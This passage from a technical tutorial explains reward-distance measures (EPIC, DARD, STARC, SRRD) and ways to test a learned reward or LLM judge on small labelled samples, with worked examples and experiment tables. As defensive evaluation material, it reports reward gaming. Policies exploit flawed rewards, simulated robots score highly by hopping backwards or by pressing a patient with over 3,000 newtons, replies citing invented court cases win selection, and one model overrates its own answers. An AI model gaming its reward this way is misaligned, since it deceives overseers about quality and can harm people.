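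Clustering rewards by EPIC distance is in effect an ensemble check that ignores differences in scale and shaping and counts only those that could affect behaviour. Like an ensemble, it cannot detect an error that all the rewards share, but such errors are less likely when the rewards are learned from different kinds of data.

A large distance between two learned rewards supports a firmer conclusion than a small one. If they are 0.6 apart, at least one must be 0.3 or more from the true reward, whatever the true reward is. The developer can also find which transitions contribute most to the distance. The squared distance is a quarter of the average squared difference between the two canonical rewards, after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the developer can sort the sampled transitions by this difference. For the faulty parcel reward, the entire distance of 0.06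 comes from two of the 200 recorded moves, the only delivery to reception and the only one to the loading bay. A person could look at just those two moves and tell which reward ranks them correctly.

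## Reward distances that use the environment's dynamics

EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, so it also evaluates the parcel robot's reward on impossible moves, such as a jump from the lobby to the basement. This does no harm if somebody wrote the reward as a formula, but a learned reward could output almost anything for such a jump. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* argues that these arbitrary values can dominate the distance. Several newer distances use the environment's dynamics to avoid most impossible moves, but they require the developer to know something about how the new environment behaves.

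### DARD: staying close to possible transitions

The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's last step, the Pearson distance, and changes the canonical form to

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here S' is a state the agent could reach from s in one move, and S'' is a state it could reach from s'. A transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, supplies both. The averages still cancel potential shaping, but they are now mostly over moves the robot could make. The exception is the last term, which uses jumps from a neighbour of s to a neighbour of s'. Some of these jumps are impossible, but they span a few metres rather than the whole building.

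The experimenters tested DARD in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal among moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They measured how far several rewards were from the true reward, then trained policies on each reward. The table shows the distances, computed on transitions from a random policy, and the trained policies' average return under the true reward.

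| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on recombined transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, trained on real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
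| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance from the ordinary regression reward to the true reward was almost as large as an unrelated reward's would be, yet policies trained on the regression reward did well. The distance fell to 0.014 when the experimenters trained the same kind of network on randomly recombined transitions, which include impossible jumps. This supports their explanation that extrapolation caused the large distance. In Reacher, the preference reward was closer to the true reward under EPIC than the regression reward was, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked these two rewards correctly, and did so again on transitions from an expert policy.

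The evidence is limited. Each environment had only two rewards of the kind a developer would normally learn, and the experimenters chose input features for Bouncing Balls that would make extrapolation errors likely. A DARD value also means little by itself, because a reward with a distance of 0.110 led to good policies in Bouncing Balls while one with a distance of 0.064 led to bad policies in Reacher. In a further test with 128 randomly weighted rewards in Reacher, rewards with small distances usually led to high returns. Some exceptions occurred because training had not yet found a good policy for a suitable reward.

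DARD did badly in PointMaze, a maze task where EPIC had worked well. On transitions from a random policy, the DARD distance between the true reward and one learned by regression was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. The time steps in PointMaze are so short that all the moves from a state earn nearly the same reward. When DARD subtracts their average, little remains except the reward network's noise. If a robot moves 1 cm per step and its reward is accurate to within 2 cm, the noise is larger than the differences between moves. When the experimenters made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

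DARD also takes more computation than EPIC. With 64 possible actions, the last term requires 64 × 64 = 4,096 reward values for each transition. The Bouncing Balls comparison used 100,000 transitions, which would require about 410 million values. A large reward model that scores 1,000 inputs a second would need nearly five days to compute them, so the developer would have to sample far fewer actions and transitions.

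### STARC in three steps

Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD because it has no regret bound and because impossible transitions can still affect it. They give an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy therefore earns zero under both, yet the DARD distance between them is greater than zero.

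They propose a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. A developer calculates one in three steps:

1. Canonicalize each reward by removing everything that cannot affect the order of policies in the chosen environment, apart from scale.
2. Normalize each result by dividing it by its size, so that positive scaling makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

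EPIC follows the same steps, but its canonical form removes only potential shaping. STARC also removes redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not their average. One formula that does both is value-adjusted levelling:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

The average is over the next states S' that the environment's dynamics produce, and taking it removes redistribution. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. Potential shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, and this change cancels shaping's effect on the reward. The result is how much better action a is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in state s, called the advantage in reinforcement learning.

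In the parcel office, treat the choice of destination as a single action. The true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, and the faulty learned reward gives 10, 0 and 6. A policy that picks a destination at random earns 5.33 on average under either reward. The canonical values are therefore 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33 for the true reward, and 4.67, −5.33 and 0.67 for the faulty one. Dividing each list by its length, the square root of its sum of squares, gives

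true: 0.66, 0.09, −0.75

faulty: 0.66, −0.75, 0.09

The straight-line distance between these lists is 1.19, on a scale from 0 to 2. If the corridor to A is closed, only B and C remain and the average is 3. The canonical values are then 3 and −3 for the true reward and −3 and 3 for the faulty one, so the distance rises to 2. Using the new building's dynamics therefore reveals that the two rewards are exact opposites there, whereas a distance that ignored the dynamics would not have changed.

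### What soundness and completeness guarantee

Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward R₁, and J₂ the expected return under the learned reward R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns in the environment. Soundness therefore limits how much of this gap a developer could lose by switching from any policy to one that scores higher under the learned reward. This matches the introduction's pairwise standard of trustworthiness, with the right-hand side as the tolerance ε.

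A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies ranked as above, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then means that some change of policy that looks acceptable under the learned reward would cause a large loss of true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

EPIC is neither, even though it has a regret bound. The bound is proportional to the size of the reward's values, which can be very large even when the differences between policies are tiny. For example, suppose a robot chooses once between actions 1 and 2. Each action moves it straight ahead half the time and sideways half the time, and then the episode ends.

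| | Action 1, straight | Action 1, sideways | Average | Action 2, straight | Action 2, sideways | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10.1 | −9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −10.1 | −0.1 |
| Learned reward | 9.9 | −10.1 | −0.1 | 10.1 | −9.9 | 0.1 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01. But action 2 is better under the learned reward, and a robot that follows it loses 0.2, the entire possible gain. EPIC's regret bound still holds, because it is at least 3.2 here. Value-adjusted levelling replaces the large values with the averages 0.1 and −0.1, which have opposite signs in the two rewards, so the STARC distance is 2.

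EPIC fails completeness because it can also assign a positive distance to rewards that always agree. Suppose a robot earns reward only by knocking on a door. One reward gives 1 if the door opens and 0.1 if it stays shut, and the other swaps these values. The same behaviour is optimal for both under any dynamics, but their EPIC distance is greater than zero.

STARC's theorems show that U and L exist, but they don't provide values that a developer could use to turn a distance of 0.3 into a maximum loss. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, all reachable. Any two STARC distances agree to within a constant factor, but the factor may be large, so the choice among them still matters in practice.

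### How STARC performed

Skalse's group compared 223 ways of measuring the distance between two rewards, using randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For 49,152 pairs of random rewards, they calculated each distance and the regret from optimizing one reward when the other was true. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with value-adjusted levelling. EPIC therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and STARC for about 73% (the squared correlations).

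The correlation also depended on how the distance was calculated. Measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. EPIC's canonical form, combined with a measure that depends only on the largest values, had a correlation of 0.052. A version of value-adjusted levelling that removed shaping but not redistribution did about as well as the full version when the experimenters weighted each transition by its probability. This suggests that much of STARC's advantage comes from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen.

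The test used random rewards with exact values instead of networks fitted to data, so it didn't include the extrapolation errors that DARD was designed to avoid. The experimenters also knew the dynamics exactly.

In a larger test, they used Reacher, whose states have 11 continuous dimensions. They used samples to estimate the STARC distance between the true reward and each of four others whose relation to it was clear in advance.

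| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Distance one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 | Fairly small |
| A random reward | 1.38 | About 1.41 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but two equivalent rewards appear to be 0.90 apart. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which can only increase the measured distance when the rewards are identical. A developer who saw 0.90 for a learned reward could not tell whether it was nearly perfect or badly wrong. As a precaution, the developer could add random shaping to one of the rewards and measure the distance between the shaped version and the original. If that distance is also about 0.90, then 0.90 is the lowest value to expect from the estimate.

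The calculation also requires an estimate of V for each reward. The developer chooses a fixed policy, runs it in the new environment, and trains a network to predict the policy's return from each state. These steps don't optimize the learned reward, so the developer can do them before deciding whether to trust it.

### Comparing rewards when many transitions are missing

DARD and STARC are easiest to use when the developer can get both rewards' values for any transition. But the trusted reward may exist only as labels on recorded transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses this case. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

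Missing labels distort EPIC's averages because the standard estimate divides by the full number of transitions, even when some are missing. If there should be eight labels of 10 but only two are present, the estimate is 20/8 = 2.5 instead of 10. Nyanhongo and colleagues showed this with eight states and rewards that were all equal except for random shaping. Canonicalization should have given the same value every time. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the canonicalized value was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

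Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) bases its averages on the transitions in the data. It has eight terms:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ contains those that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the data, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but they average over different sets of states, so the potentials of S₁ to S₄ no longer cancel. Each of the other four terms removes one of these potentials. These terms also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

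Only the last two terms need jumps that don't follow the environment's dynamics, and the data probably contain some of these jumps because of how the sets overlap. One alternative is to keep EPIC and divide by the number of labels found, and another is to predict the missing labels by regression. Nyanhongo's group tried variants of both, and SRRD still did better than EPIC and DARD.

With 1,024 transitions and 128 samples for the averages, SRRD requires on the order of 17 million calculations, compared with 130,000 for EPIC. Nyanhongo and colleagues still prefer it to STARC, because estimating V requires an iterative procedure that can take almost as long as training a policy. In one test, they used the distances to identify agents by rewards inferred from their behaviour. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were more alike, and rewards from different agents less alike, than under the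 other distances. This result is encouraging for comparing sparse data, but it doesn't show that SRRD predicts which reward will train a better policy.

### When the developer has to guess the new dynamics

A distance calculated with the wrong dynamics can be badly misleading. In the earlier corner example, "forward" has a true reward of 1 wherever the robot ends up, and the alternative is a detour worth 3. The learned reward for "forward" is 11 if the robot goes straight and −9 if it goes sideways. If the robot goes straight with probability p, the learned reward for "forward" averages 20p − 9, which exceeds the detour's 3 when p is above 0.6.

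Suppose the developer guesses that p is 0.55 on the new floor. The learned average is then 2, both rewards prefer the detour, and the STARC distance is 0. If p is really 0.65, the learned average is 4, the learned reward prefers "forward", and the distance is 2. Underestimating p by 0.1 therefore changes the computed distance from 2, the worst possible value, to 0, the best. The distance changes this abruptly because there are only two options. With more options, it would usually change more gradually.

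EPIC would give this pair a distance above zero whatever the floor was like. The developer would therefore get a warning even if nobody knew how slippery the new floor would be, but would get the same warning if the robot never left the old building. A practical compromise is to calculate the STARC distance for several plausible versions of the dynamics and use the largest. If even that distance is small, the exact probability doesn't matter much.

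Errors in a transition model can make DARD too high or too low, unless the two rewards differ only by shaping or scale, in which case their distance is zero even if the model is completely wrong. A model that predicts impossible transitions can make two rewards look different even if they agree on every possible one. It is more dangerous for the model to omit possible transitions on which the rewards disagree. For example, a driving model trained on ordinary traffic might never predict a collision, so two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions could appear equivalent. Including recorded collisions among the transitions on which DARD compares the rewards would expose the difference.

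The DARD experiments included a mild case of this. Learned transition models usually gave almost the same distances as the simulators. But in Reacher, on an expert's transitions, using the learned model reduced the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210. The model tended to place the arm's tip too far from the target, where the rewards were easier to predict, so the distances missed some of the rewards' errors.

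Skalse and colleagues don't regard the need for dynamics as a serious limitation, because a developer can calculate STARC distances from samples of the new environment without knowing its transition probabilities. This works well in a simulator but is harder with a real robot, since averaging over an action's results means trying the action repeatedly from the same state. If the new building isn't open yet, the developer can't collect samples there.

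### Whether smaller distances go with better policies

Two studies from 2026 give different impressions of how useful reward distances are. Both used EPIC, so their results are more informative about reward distances in general than about the newer distances.

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* used a vision-language model that scores how well a camera image matches a written goal. The researchers improved it without reward labels by training it to respect the structure of the task. In CartPole, for example, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a mirror image should get the same score as the original. In MountainCar, they instead trained the score to change in proportion to the state. The EPIC distance from the true reward fell in all four environments:

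| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar (driving a car up a hill) | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach (moving a robot arm to a target) | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube (turning a cube in a robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 |

Policies also learned faster with the improved rewards and often reached a higher true return. But the evidence is only four before-and-after comparisons, and the reward model kept changing while each policy trained. McKinney and colleagues found that a policy trained alongside its reward model can do well even if a new policy trained on the finished reward would fail.

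*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, is less encouraging. It introduced BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code after seeing the results. These rewards are not fitted to data, but the method of comparison is the same. For four systems and 14 simulated robot tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the task's supplied reference reward.

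The rank correlation between distance and the policies' benchmark scores was −0.08 on ten manipulation tasks and +0.08 on four movement tasks. On individual tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction. The revisions also didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference. On the manipulation tasks, the policies improved between the first and last rounds, but the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and it rose in 10.

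Two features of the study could explain this. All the sampled transitions came from competent policies, so the distances didn't cover the clumsy behaviour of a new policy. The comparison also included only the best reward from each round, which removed most of the very bad ones. A distance can easily separate good rewards from useless ones, as EPIC did in PointMaze, but still fail to rank several good ones correctly.

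Another reason is that EPIC ignores shaping, which can greatly change how quickly training finds the best policy. When training time is limited, a reward that guides the robot towards its goal may produce a better policy than the reference reward does, even if its distance from the reference is above zero. DARD and STARC also remove shaping, so they would share this problem.

The reference reward can also be a poor standard. In a separate part of the study, two of the researchers watched simulated humanoid robots rewarded for walking or crawling. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, and they judged all 9 unnatural. Hand-written policies earned comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons,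 enough to cause severe pain. The distance measurements didn't include these tasks, so these flaws don't directly explain the missing correlation. But they show that a learned reward can be very close to the reference reward and still fail to express what people want.

### The one-step case for language models

For a language model that writes a single reply, STARC becomes much simpler. The state is the prompt x and the action is the reply y. The episode then ends, so V(S') is zero. V(x) is the average score of the replies that some fixed policy π would write to the prompt. Value-adjusted levelling becomes

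c(R)(x, y) = R(x, y) − E[R(x, y')], with y' drawn from π

Canonicalization here subtracts each prompt's mean score. The result is the same if another prompt follows, provided the reply doesn't influence that prompt, because the next prompt's expected value is then added once and subtracted once through V(x), so it cancels.

The previous section derived the same subtraction by adapting EPIC, but the adapted version does not have EPIC's guarantees. STARC justifies the subtraction directly because its fixed policy can be any policy, including the existing language model.

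Suppose a trusted judge and a learned reward both score three replies to each of two prompts.

| Reply | Trusted score | Learned score | Trusted, minus mean | Learned, minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Medical 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| Medical 3 | 2 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| Legal 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The raw scores have a correlation of 0.79, but much of it arises because both sets of scores are higher for the medical prompt, and a policy can't choose its prompts. After subtracting each prompt's mean score, the correlation ρ is 0.25. The STARC distance, √(2 − 2ρ), is 1.22, which correctly reflects that the learned reward scores the worst medical reply highest.

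In this case it is also possible to calculate the constant in the soundness bound. Suppose the developer samples n replies to each prompt, and σ is the root mean square of the trusted scores after subtracting the means. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing it can reduce the average trusted score by at most

σ × √(2n) × d

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the worst case is two policies that always pick different replies. With 8 replies per prompt and a distance of 0.2, the loss is at most 0.8σ. With 1,000 replies at the same distance, the limit is 8.9σ, because more replies give a policy more chances to pick one that the reward overrates. The bound covers only policies that choose among the sampled replies. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that writes replies outside the sample, and the distance gives no information about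 those.

The distance also counts differences in scale between prompts. Suppose a learned reward ranks the replies to every prompt correctly but triples the score gaps between replies to legal questions. The best reply to each prompt stays the same, but the reward will now give a higher score to a policy that gives slightly better legal advice and noticeably worse medical advice. A developer who only needs to pick the best reply to each prompt can normalize each prompt's scores separately. If a policy will train on all the prompts together, it is safer to use one scale for all of them.

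The main experiments on DARD, STARC and SRRD used control tasks, games and medical records, so they provide no direct evidence of how well this one-step distance predicts the results of training a language model. The mathematics supports using it to rank policies over a fixed set of replies, but a developer would still have to test how well it works on real reward models.

The simplification also fails in long conversations, where γV(S') differs from reply to reply and the developer has to estimate it, for example with simulated users. If a reward gives extra points for legal questions, it encourages the model to steer users towards them. Subtracting each prompt's mean would remove those extra points and hide this incentive.

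## Testing the reward on a small labelled sample from the new environment

Computing a reward distance requires trusted scores to compare with the learned reward, and in a new environment those scores usually have to come from people. Careful labels are expensive, so a developer may only be able to afford a few hundred. That is enough to detect a reward that is often wrong about ordinary behaviour. The choice of examples largely determines whether the labels also reveal the errors that an optimizer would exploit.

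### Choosing what to label

The developer first draws situations at random from the new environment, such as prompts from the new users or trips in the new building. Several policies of different quality should then generate the replies or trajectories, because the existing policy alone would produce few examples of very good or very bad behaviour, and a policy in training may produce both.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied which test examples best predict the results of optimization. They trained ten reward models, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the learned reward's accuracy on a test set and how much of the achievable improvement a policy attained when optimized on that learned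 reward.

The most informative pairs contain a middling reply and a poor one for best-of-n sampling, but a very good reply and a middling one for PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and Wen's group think the difference arises because it moves the policy further, so the order among good replies matters more. Which model wrote the replies mattered less, and using only replies from the model they later optimized brought no consistent benefit. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include some very good replies, if necessary from a stronger model or a human expert.

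The sample should also include winners of a best-of-n selection, as in the earlier tests. People can compare the highest-scoring of 100 replies with a randomly chosen reply to the same prompt. For the parcel robot, the 100 candidates could be recorded or simulated trips with the same start and destination. This selection is a mild form of optimization, which shifts the distribution of replies by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. But it doesn't train a policy, and only the labellers see the winners.

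A budget of 250 comparisons could cover 200 ordinary pairs and 50 winners. The developer should report the two results separately rather than average them, because no policy produces that mixture. Examples chosen because an ensemble disagreed about them also need a separate result, unless the developer weights each one by the inverse of its selection probability.

The tester must also choose between more prompts and more replies per prompt. When Wen's group held the total number of replies fixed, more replies per prompt generally gave better predictions. But ranking five replies takes more comparisons than ranking two, and when they held the number of comparisons fixed, the benefit was small for best-of-n sampling and insignificant for PPO. With a small budget, two replies to each of many prompts seems a sensible default.

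### What 160 correct pairs out of 200 can show

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as people do. If it ranks 160 of 200 pairs correctly, the estimate and its 95% interval are

0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.8 ± 0.055

so the true accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. This assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 40 prompts with five pairs each, and that errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 pairs then carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 72% and 88%.

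An interval this wide makes a moderate decline hard to detect. If the reward model was right on 85% of 200 pairs from the old environment, the measured drop of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of more than 7 points, so the model's true accuracy may not have fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size, the developer would need about 900 pairs from each environment.

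The interval is even less informative about rare errors that the reward model scores highly. Suppose one reply in 1,000 cites court cases that don't exist, and the reward model gives every such reply a higher score than any honest one. The 200 pairs contain 400 replies, so the chance that even one of them cites a fake case is only 33%. If one does, the reward model probably misjudges only that pair, which lowers its measured accuracy by half a percentage point.

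The 50 winners are far more informative. They come from 5,000 replies, which almost certainly include some with invented cases, and each of these wins unless another such reply beats it. About 5 of the 50 winners would cite invented cases, or about 32 with 1,000 replies per prompt. If the labellers find no invented cases in the 50 winners, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,600 replies contain them. Showing this with randomly chosen replies would take nearly 5,000 labels. The smaller sample is enough only if the faulty replies score highest, but those are the ones that matter for optimization.

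There is a simple model in which ordinary accuracy would be enough. Wen's group suppose that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If a is the pairwise accuracy, then under these assumptions

gain in true reward / gain in learned reward = cos²(π(1 − a))

This is 0.35 for an accuracy of 70%, 0.65 for 80% and 0.90 for 90%. Under the independent-noise model, optimization becomes less efficient as accuracy falls, but it never reduces the true reward. In their experiments, however, learned rewards with similar accuracy behaved differently. With one model as the true reward, best-of-n sampling caused almost no decline in true reward, while with another, nearly every learned reward eventually led to a noticeable decline. The independent-noise model evidently leaves out the kind of error that causes overoptimization.

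### Calibration and accuracy among the top scores

Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, matters when a developer uses the scores to decide which replies to accept and which to send to a person.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts predictions into groups, often ten, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A small sample inflates ECE. With 100 labels spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance.

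A low ECE also doesn't show that the predictions are useful. If half of all answers are correct, a model that always predicts 50% has an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes this model from a more informative one. The constant prediction scores 0.25, while a model that predicts 90% for half the answers and 10% for the rest, and is right about those frequencies, scores 0.09. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the rank correlation between ECE and the optimized policy's performance was only 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO, so measuring calibration can't replace testing the ranking.

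A reward that is well calibrated on average can also be overconfident in its highest scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge from a 27-billion-parameter language model that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They tested it on 1,024 answers in each of five subjects. The table shows how often answers were correct when the judge gave them a probability above 0.9, before any calibration. The intervals are calculated from the number of answers.

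| Subject | Answers scored above 0.9 | Share that were correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 128 | 87% | 81% to 93% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 224 | 94% | 91% to 97% |
| Following precise instructions | 197 | 91% | 87% to 95% |
| Graduate-level science | 49 | 76% | 64% to 88% |
| Programming | 487 | 74% | 70% to 78% |

A developer who had tested the judge only on the first three subjects might have accepted any answer scored above 0.9, and about a quarter of the accepted programs would have been wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads code without running it cannot detect the unusual inputs on which the code fails.

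A small labelled sample can also correct the probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, replaces each probability p with

σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

and chooses a and b to fit the labels. For this judge, 1,024 mathematics answers gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which turns a probability of 50% into 36% and one of 90% into 85%. The correction reduced the ECE in the other four subjects too, but for programming it was still 0.142. Refitting the two numbers with 100 programming labels reduced it to 0.090. Because Platt scaling with a positive a keeps all the answers in the same order, it cannot repair a reward model that ranks them wrongly.

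### Testing the average error for each policy

Calibration on one policy's replies may not hold for another's, even if the prompts stay the same. A judge that overrates long replies will overestimate a policy that writes longer ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a test of whether the calibration still holds, which requires labels on replies from each policy being tested.

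The developer first labels a sample of the existing policy's replies and fits a curve f that converts the judge's score S into the expected label. The curve never decreases, so a higher score never predicts a worse label. For a new policy, the developer labels a further 50 to 200 replies and calculates the gap Y − f(S) for each, where Y is the label. The reason for using this gap is an identity:

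average label − average calibrated score = average gap

If the average gap is zero, the calibrated scores give the right average quality for the new policy, even if many individual scores are wrong. If the gap differs significantly from zero, the developer does not use the scores to estimate the policy's quality, and either recalibrates them with labels from that policy or relies on labels alone.

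For example, suppose 100 replies from a new policy have an average calibrated score of 0.72 and an average label of 0.66, and the gaps (label minus score) have a standard deviation of 0.2. The average gap is −0.06 and its standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the gap is three standard errors from zero and the policy fails. An average gap of −0.02 would pass, but its interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.02, so the scores could still be too high by 0.06. A pass is more informative when the interval is narrower.

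Landesberg and Narayan tried the test on 4,961 chatbot prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 supplying the labels in place of people. They calibrated the judge on replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested four other policies. The calibration held for the same model with a different random seed or a different system prompt, and for a larger Llama model. It failed for a policy they designed to write unhelpful, confusing replies, which the calibrated scores overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini significantly overrated its own answers, by 0.065, which is a good reason not to let a model judge itself without labels.

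When the researchers used the judge's raw scores, their 95% intervals contained the true average in none of 50 runs. When they calibrated the scores and used a method that accounted for uncertainty in the calibration curve, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The test can miss errors that cancel on average, which is a serious weakness if the reward will be optimized. If the judge overrates long replies by 0.2 and underrates short ones by 0.2, a policy that writes equal numbers of each has an average gap of zero. A policy trained on those scores would learn to write long replies, and the errors would no longer cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the scores into ten bands and checking the gap in each, which would reveal errors that cancel between bands. They also warn that a new policy may receive scores beyond the range of the labelled ones, where the curve is flat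 and not based on any data. A developer can also check long and short replies separately.

Before training, the developer can approximate the optimized policy most closely by picking the highest-reward reply from each set of 100 generated by the existing model, then applying the test to the 50 winners. If the reward inflates some replies, the average gap among the winners should be clearly negative even when the gap for ordinary replies is close to zero. This requires labellers to rate the winners as well as compare them.

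The test needs a small change for a reward model trained only on comparisons, because the model's scores include an unknown constant for each prompt. The developer can compare the model's average predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply in a pair with how often they do. If the average prediction is 86% and people prefer the higher-scoring reply in 160 of 200 pairs (80%), the gap is −6 percentage points, with an interval from −11.5 to −0.5. The model is then overconfident in the new environment, though perhaps only slightly.

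### Whether calibration lasts while the policy trains

The unhelpful policy shows that calibration can fail on a new policy, but its designers made it bad on purpose. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the more relevant case, in which the policy changes because it is training on the judge's scores. They calibrated their judge once, on mathematics answers from four other language models, and then froze it. They used its probabilities as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps. They checked each of the 25,600 training answers against an answer key that the judge never saw.

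The judge stayed fairly accurate throughout, with an ECE of 0.074 on the policy's answers. A second judge, built from the same language model but reading the probability from the model's next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 after the same calibration. The first judge's average score remained 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers at every stage, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the answer key itself (76.9%).

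This result also shows why a developer should look at the size of the gap as well as its statistical significance. With 25,600 labels, a steady gap of 0.05 is certainly not zero, so a strict test would reject a reward that trained the policy about as well as the true reward did. With 100 labels, the same test would miss the gap more often than not. A better rule is to decide in advance how large a gap would be harmful, and to accept the scores only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

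Calibration failed in a second experiment with harder problems, where the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly got wrong before. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. A hundred labelled answers to such problems would probably have revealed this before training. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the policy still improved by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 when the answer key was the reward. The change in the problems hurt calibration more than the change in the policy had.

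The experiment is a favourable case in other ways. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, the answers were objectively right or wrong, and training was short. Calibration might not last as well for open-ended advice, or for a policy as capable as its judge. The experiment also had only one run for each reward.

### Changes that should not matter

Some tests can reuse existing labels. The developer takes pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, makes a change that should not affect which option is better, and counts how often the ranking flips. The change might be a paraphrase or a different layout for a language model, or a new carpet colour or a slightly different camera angle for a robot. If 18 of 200 pairs flip, the flip rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 13%. Someone should check a few of the altered pairs, because a careless paraphrase can change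 the meaning and make a flip correct.

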